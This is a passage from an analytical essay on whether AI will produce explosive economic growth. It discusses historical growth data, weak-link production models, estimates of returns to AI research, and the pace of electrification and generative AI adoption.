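Garfinkel proposed that growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and that nothing before then suggested they would. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, did little formal research and could send information no faster than a horse or ship could travel. If growth sped up because these conditions changed, there is less reason to expect another acceleration in an economy that is already industrial.

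Christiano replied that the data since 1500, which are the best available, show the growth rate rising over several centuries, which fits badly with a sudden switch between two steady rates. A model with separate eras also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same, and that the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World may explain part of the early rise. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems fair to both sides.

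In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Output still becomes infinite in finite time if B is 0.5, so the important question is whether B is above zero. Garfinkel's own estimate from population data up to 1700 ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both steady growth (B = 0) and considerable acceleration, so the data can't settle whether B is above zero.

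Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but noted that this doesn't mean future growth will be steady. Hanson's model is episodic and has the most extreme forecast of all. An episodic history is reassuring only if the episodes are over, and two or three are too few to tell. Christiano similarly treated history as a reason to say "maybe, maybe not" about another acceleration and then look at what technology is doing. For Christiano, even that was a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

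### Output as a clock for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo has a different objection, which would apply even if the growth data were perfect. People often use economic growth to define when powerful AI arrives, or to measure how gradually it arrives. One common definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters more and could easily come before growth rises.

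Economic growth is a late effect of better AI, because companies first have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI has to become cheap enough to do ordinary jobs. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most work but might be worth the money to a political faction. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from economic output to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, and points out as a precedent that European powers already dominated the world's oceans by 1700, before world output began its rapid rise.

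Kokotajlo accepts that growth could also rise before anything irreversible happens, perhaps years before. The argument is that ordinary growth is good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed production, but much weaker evidence that nothing irreversible is about to happen.

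## Economic estimates of bottlenecks and of returns to research

Economic growth could stay ordinary even with very capable AI if the economy still depended on work that AI couldn't do. In an early paper on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such a task a *weak link*, because it limits total output however well the other tasks are done. In the usual example, better engines would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

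How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As the elasticity rises, producers can offset more of a shortage of one input by using more of another. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one input makes unlimited output possible.

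### A worked example

Suppose we divide the economy's tasks into those that AI does and those that only people can do. Economists usually combine the two with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = [a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, X is the output of the AI tasks, Z is the output of the human tasks and σ is the elasticity. If X and Z both start at 1, then a is the share of spending that goes to the AI tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to

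1/Y = a/X + (1 − a)/Z.

Suppose AI does half the tasks, measured by spending, so a is 0.5, and output starts at 1. If AI becomes ten times as productive, 1/Y is 0.05 + 0.5, and output rises to about 1.8. If AI becomes infinitely productive, the first term disappears and output only doubles, so the first tenfold improvement brings most of the possible gain. If infinitely productive AI does nine tenths of the tasks, 1/Y falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

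Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general result that unlimited productivity in tasks with a spending share of *a* multiplies output by (1/(1 − *a*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of spending on AI's tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
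| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The elasticity can matter more than the amount of automation. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Chad Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. That matches the table at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.75, the same automation would multiply output by eight.

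The table also assumes that people produce no more in the remaining tasks than before. But if AI takes over half the tasks, the workers who did them can move to the other half. If people did all the work at first and everyone is equally good at every task, Z then doubles, and at an elasticity of 0.5 output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for such moves, unlike the one-line formula.

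### An elasticity borrowed from earlier machines

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. The evidence for it comes from an adjacent field, studies of how easily machines and workers replaced each other in the past. They cite a review that puts the average estimate at 0.3, and two newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

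Estimates of the elasticity of substitution vary enough to change the conclusion. If nine tenths of spending is on automated tasks, unlimited AI multiplies output by 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 215 at 0.7. The studies also relied on ordinary differences in wages, prices and equipment. Nobody has observed what happens when one kind of work becomes free and unlimited, so applying these estimates to that case is a large extrapolation.

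Computers offer a closer precedent, because they became vastly cheaper and more abundant, as AI might. The share of US business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on it. The decline is what an elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts. This is good evidence that a large increase in one kind of work doesn't produce similar growth in the whole economy, but it doesn't show how many kinds of work AI will be able to do.

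### Jones and Tonetti's scenarios

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms do each task with a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. They fitted it to US data, mostly from 1950 to 2023 for business as a whole and from 1987 to 2017 for particular industries. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

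No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year firms automated about 2% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In their own checks, halving ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation reduces the minimum lead of machines over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

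To model the future, they add a feedback loop in which automation helps researchers produce ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run the model at two speeds.

| | AI continues the past | AI makes every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in the next few decades | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
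| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the slow scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Whether machines will eventually do everything has almost no effect on output for the next 75 years in this scenario, because people still do enough essential tasks to hold it back in either case.

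The fast scenario starts too high, the same problem Davidson found in Roodman's curve. Growth is already 4.2% a year at the beginning of the simulation, about twice the long-run US rate. The scenario's growth rate for 2040 also changed between versions, from 9.6% in the March paper to 13% in Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

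### Coey's criticism of the model

Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects fast growth. His best objection is that the model assumes new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In a real economy, the scarcest tasks earn the highest returns, so companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at them. Weak links would then disappear faster than the historical average suggests. But companies had this incentive throughout the 20th century too, so the data already include its past effects. We should expect a larger effect now only if we think AI makes it easier to solve the particular problems that companies choose to work on.

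Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas. An advance in AI research and an advance in farming count as the same thing, so the model can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. He adds that AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. If so, estimates fitted to past data would be too low.

He suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside machines and people. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so this may change less than it seems to. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if companies could add them faster than other machines. Finally, he suggests that people and AI might do the hard tasks together. Better AI would then make workers more productive at these weak links, and output could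 rise well before full automation.

Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. His objections are reasons to doubt the dates in the table, but they don't supply other dates.

### What double-digit growth would need

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do but not in economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September 2026, they call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, but say the uncertainty is enormous and the figure isn't a forecast.

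Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. An ordinary textbook model produces one if machines replace labour, because output no longer depends on a slowly growing supply of workers. They argue that double-digit growth would need five assumptions to hold together:

1. Companies automate quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
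3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. If AI makes a sector's output grow by 40% a year and the sector has 30% of spending, it adds 12 percentage points to growth. If falling prices cut its share to 10%, it adds only 4 points, even with output growing as fast as before, because buyers would have moved their money to things that remain scarce, such as land, personal care or messy jobs that AI does badly. The falling income share of computers is a precedent.

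The point about cyberattacks has a similar basis. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

However, a long enough list of necessary assumptions can make almost anything look unlikely. If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true. At 95% each, the chance would be 77%. They are probably not independent, since AI that could automate research would be more likely to automate the rest of the economy. The argument therefore depends on how doubtful each assumption is rather than on their number.

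Moll has bet on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The rise has to be above the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count, and only humans count toward the population.

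At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Each side presumably thinks the odds favour it, and $40,000 might matter less to a winner in a booming economy, so 20% is not an agreed forecast. The bet is also only a loose test of what Moll and Imas wrote, because if growth reached 12% in 2032, their claim about double-digit growth would be wrong but Moll would still win.

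### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to Jones. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

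This is partly right. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines do every task, whatever the elasticity. But Bayesian Investor expects energy to become the new limit, and the same formula applies to energy. If solar panels and power stations grew by 10% a year, they could hold back an economy of robots much as slowly improving workers do now. The forecast for robots is an extrapolation from METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer programming tasks, and it relies on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern.

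Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Their case for explosive growth relies partly on the feedback loop Davidson described, in which AI workers take the place of a growing population. Moll and Imas could agree with most of this, since they also think an explosion is possible in theory.

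Epoch AI's GATE model includes weak links and still forecasts very high growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50 to 70%. GATE's elasticity is 0.61, about twice Jones and Tonetti's. In the one-line formula, unlimited AI in 30% of the economy raises output by 17% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 75% at 0.61. If these gains arrived over five years, growth from this source alone would be about 3% a year at the lower elasticity and 12% at the higher one. So GATE's higher figures come partly from the elasticity and partly from how quickly AI takes over tasks. The historical studies of machines and workers don't measure that speed.

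### When AI does the research

Moll and Imas's fifth assumption is that AI will automate research and so speed up technological progress. Semi-endogenous models assume that research gets harder over time, which would slow that progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this rising difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them, and found falling research productivity in field after field. In computer chips, keeping up Moore's law came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

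The usual equation for this is

growth rate of technology = δ × E^λ / A^β

where E is research effort, A is the level that technology has reached and δ is a constant. The exponent λ says how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β says how quickly progress gets harder as the level rises. Jones and Tonetti take a λ of 1 and, in this notation, a β of 3 from Bloom and colleagues' work. With those values, research effort has to rise eightfold (2³) every time technology doubles, just to keep the growth rate from falling.

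Now suppose that A is the quality of AI software and that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A gives

growth rate of software = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The equation is the same as Roodman's for the world economy, with λ − β in place of B. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

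| λ − β | Second doubling takes | Time until the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 6 months | Never |
| −0.1 | 6.4 months | Never |

A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating progress driven by AI improving its own software without more hardware. The table shows that passing the threshold wouldn't be enough to make the explosion sudden. With a difference of 0.1, progress would look nearly steady for the first few years.

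### Estimates of the ratio for software

Researchers can't observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. In a period of steady progress, rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 means the loop accelerates.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year on the log scale (about 2.5-fold) and research staff at leading AI companies by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, by Ho and Whitfill for vision and language models, and by Eth and Davidson for several areas of AI.

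| Estimate | What it covers | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |

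These estimates are much higher than the economy-wide ratio of 1/3 implied by Jones and Tonetti's values, so AI software seems to have been an unusually productive field. But four of the six ranges extend both below and above 1, so the data can't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

The ratio depends heavily on the efficiency measure used. Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a benchmark score would give a ratio of 3.0, and Zhu's 40% yearly fall in prices would give 0.6. Neither measures software alone, because prices also depend on hardware and companies' profit margins. Tadepalli's main source removes the hardware gains, but it covers only a few openly available models over a short period, so he averages it with three estimates of how efficiently companies train models.

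### Why better software might not be enough

The simple equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore applies the weak-link model to AI research itself and distinguishes progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

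The table shows how the two interact in his formula. It uses an elasticity of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, and gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers could produce alone.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour hardly helps, because the tasks left to people still limit output. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% of tasks doesn't help either, because the same computing power has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do to each pass a threshold.

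Efficiency, with its ratio of 1.07, has to meet the condition in the last section. Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic staff have sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but they published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Attributing 46% of the trend to software gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

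This is a bold step, because it uses METR's 96 tasks to represent everything an AI researcher does. If the longest and vaguest tasks make up more of research than of METR's tests, or if they are hard for AI for reasons other than length, progress in capability will be slower than estimated.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them, and the efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates.

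### Borrowed and measured numbers

Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends almost entirely on data from before modern AI, whereas Tadepalli's depends mostly on data about AI.

| Number | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks in the economy | 0.3 | Borrowed from studies of machines and workers |
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | Borrowed from US business or the computer industry |
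| Difficulty of finding ideas in the economy | λ = 1, β = 3 | Borrowed from Bloom and colleagues |
| Elasticity between AI research tasks | 0.61, range 0–0.83 | Borrowed from GATE |
| Growth of AI efficiency | 0.92 a year | Measured on AI |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 a year | Measured at AI companies |
| Growth of AI's time horizon | 1.93 a year | Measured on AI |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | Estimated from AI data |
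| Spread of task lengths | 1.31 | Measured by timing people on METR's tasks |

The borrowed elasticity matters much less in Tadepalli's model than in Jones and Tonetti's. Learning its true value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. This is because the elasticity affects only the capability ratio, which is higher than an explosion requires. Even with an elasticity of zero, the ratio would be about 1.35 if the other inputs kept their central values. So for this question, better measurements of AI would help more than further studies of factories and machines.

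### Does limited computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more AI labour can't replace it if a new idea has to be tested in a large training run. Suppose experiments account for half the cost of AI research and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5. Unlimited AI labour would then only double the pace of research, as in the first worked example. If the elasticity were above 1, there would be no such limit.

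Estimates of this elasticity vary too widely to settle the matter. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 study, as Tadepalli summarises it, has results ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's own model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as "compute". It leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, so his 49% figure is not evidence against the view that experiments are the real bottleneck.

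The ratio of 1.07 could also be too high because it attributes all past progress to growth in staff, although companies were also adding chips for experiments. If experimental computing grew fourfold a year and counted as much as staff, research effort would have grown by about 1.12 a year, not 0.86, and the ratio would be 0.82. If the number of chips then stopped growing, AI could increase only the labour half of research effort. That would halve the effective ratio to 0.41, putting the loop far below the threshold.

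A good reply to this is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a model of a given quality with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the useful experiments keep getting larger, as they would if researchers had to test new methods on the most advanced models of the day.

Other recent models make different simplifications. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) treat AI labour as abundant and compare research to picking apples, where better AI can reach higher branches. Davidson and colleagues (2026) model AI research as part of a feedback loop through the whole economy, so that more output can also pay for more chips. A chip shortage might then delay an acceleration without preventing it, and the pace would depend on how fast companies could build chip factories and power stations.

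AI companies could provide better evidence by reporting how the pace of research changes when AI labour grows much faster than the computing available for experiments. Experiments are a serious limit if the pace hardly changes while researchers wait longer for chips, but not yet if it rises nearly in proportion to the labour.

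## How earlier technologies were adopted

AI changes the economy only when people and firms use it, however fast it improves. Economists who expect adoption to take decades often cite the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. When he wrote it, offices were full of computers but productivity had barely risen. David pointed out that the first microprocessor was about 20 years old, as Edison's first lamps and power station had been in 1900.

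In 1900, electricity had not changed much either. Only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The table adds later figures from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

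| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | – | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years before 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. Electricity already supplied half of the power when the faster growth began.

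### Why the gains came late

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. Devine describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where by 1895 one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before. Later, many factories used *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines.

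The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. Firms no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

Most owners waited because their old factories still worked, and replacing them would have cost more than it saved. Electricity was also expensive for large users until regional power companies cut their prices after about 1914. And a generation of architects and engineers had to work out the new designs for each industry.

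These dates support the claim that the need to rearrange factories delayed the gains. If electric power alone had been enough, output per hour should have risen quickly before 1919, as electricity's share climbed from under 5% to half. But the figures are national totals, and the decade before 1919 included a world war. Comparing individual factories with and without the new layout would be a better test.

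David and Wright also give a cause that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests that some causes were common to the whole economy.

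Electricity therefore took four decades partly because of the economic conditions of the time. If power had been cheaper or labour scarcer in 1900, factories might have changed sooner. The mechanism may well apply to AI, but there is little reason to expect adoption to take the same number of years.

### Adoption lags across many technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

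Other work by Comin also finds that technologies now spread faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology closes by about 4% a year, a rate that halves it in 17 years. The gap closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

The 45-year average is a poor guide to how soon American firms will use AI. It covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and it depends on which date we choose for the invention. AI is already more than 45 years old if we count from the first neural networks of the 1950s, but only four if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

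A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

AI seems to fit this pattern. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from more than 150 countries. Use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Claude is only one chatbot, so the gap for AI as a whole may be different, but the example shows that a technology's presence in a country is a poor guide to how much people there use it.

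### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply

The best-known forecast of slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of a technology into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, which limits how fast the whole cycle can go. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human ever had, because it could practise against itself. Waymo's self-driving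 cars took around 20 years to develop, because Waymo had to test each version on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use evidence from AI itself. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution about complex models is that they can fail in unexpected ways. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

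The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital has to approve, buy and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

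The group's main argument is about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have the skill to use new models immediately, and few rules prevent them from doing so. If this speeds up their research, they could have far more capable AI before most other firms have adopted current models, and that AI could help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption. The group accepts that factories will adopt AI more slowly because they need robots and new equipment.

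The two sides are partly forecasting different things. Growth in the whole economy depends on typical firms, which adopt slowly, as well as eager ones, while the pace of AI research depends on a few companies that adopt AI almost immediately. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Patel cited as evidence that AI was already speeding up research, supports the AI Futures Project on this point, but it is weak evidence about how fast hospitals and law firms will change.

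### How fast generative AI has spread

*Generative AI* means systems that produce text, images or code, such as ChatGPT. The most regular US figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which surveys adults aged 18 to 64.

| Measure, August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | 5.3% |
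| Work hours saved by it | 2.1% |

Most adults now use generative AI, but about 95% of work hours still don't involve it. Surveys of regular use also give lower figures than the tracker's 40.5%. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly.

The tracker's figures for work were higher in May, when 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, for 6.3% of all work hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). The later drop could be seasonal or a quirk of the sample, so it is safer to compare the same month each year. According to Vistage, a business coaching organisation, the share of workers was 33.3% in August 2024 and 37.4% in August 2025. The share has therefore been rising steadily, but not explosively, by three or four percentage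 points a year.

Generative AI has spread faster than computers did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that its use at work had grown about as fast as that of personal computers, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. But a tracker that the same economists help to run now shows that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took. It has also spread faster than the internet, which took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two, according to Appel and colleagues.

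Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons between the adoption of generative AI and of computers are misleading, because they ignore how much people use a technology and what it costs. A computer was a large purchase in the 1980s, whereas anyone with a computer today can try a chatbot for free. Someone who asks it one question a month may count as a user. They suggest that, measured by hours of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than computers. To check this, we would need to know how many hours people spent at computers in the mid-1980s.

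In support, they cited an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024. Two years later the figure was 5.3%, above the whole range. If the share was 3.5% in 2024 and keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach half of all work hours in about 11 more years. If it was 2% in 2024, that will take less than five. Electricity took about 20 years to go from 5% of factory power to half. These calculations are only a rough guide, because growth usually slows as a technology becomes common, and an hour spent with a chatbot isn't equivalent to an hour of electric power. But they show that current data fit both a slow spread and a fast one.

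The AI Futures Project objects to judging AI by the hours people spend using it, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and it still transformed shopping. This is a good reason not to equate time with importance. But for measuring productivity, the hours AI saves are more useful than the number of people who have tried it.

The time workers save with AI is very unevenly distributed. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 US adults. More than half of the workers didn't use AI regularly, and the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the time saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, so the total gain could become large if other workers learned to save as much. But people with more education, income and seniority saved the most time, and their work may suit AI better.

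People within the same occupation differ in whether they use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use it, but that in only 40% do at least half. If the limits of the technology were the only obstacle, we would expect people with the same job to be more alike in whether they use it. Habit, training and employers' rules probably matter too, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

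### What calm productivity figures can show

US productivity has not yet surged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

We shouldn't expect AI to stand out in that figure. If workers use the 2.1% of hours they save as productively as the rest of their time, output per hour is about 2.1% higher than it would be without AI. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year. A reader of Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* pointed out that measured productivity growth can swing by 3 to 5 points in a year around a recession, easily enough to hide an effect of this size.

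Data on separate industries can show more than the national total. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in recent years, in both Europe and the US. The researchers don't claim that AI was the cause, and industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted AI sooner.

Kishor studied how professional forecasters responded to the last productivity boom, which began around 1995, partly because of computers and the internet. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists how fast they expect productivity to grow over the next ten years. From 1992 to 1998, their median forecast was 1.5% a year, and they didn't raise it until 2000, about five years after the boom began.

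| Date of forecast | Expected growth per year | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | Growth fell to 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The forecasters' error in the 1990s was understandable, because the published data showed no productivity boom. The first official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%. Statisticians later obtained better data on hours worked and began to count software as investment, and the estimate rose to 2.7%. A forecast of 1.5% was optimistic compared with the figures available at the time.

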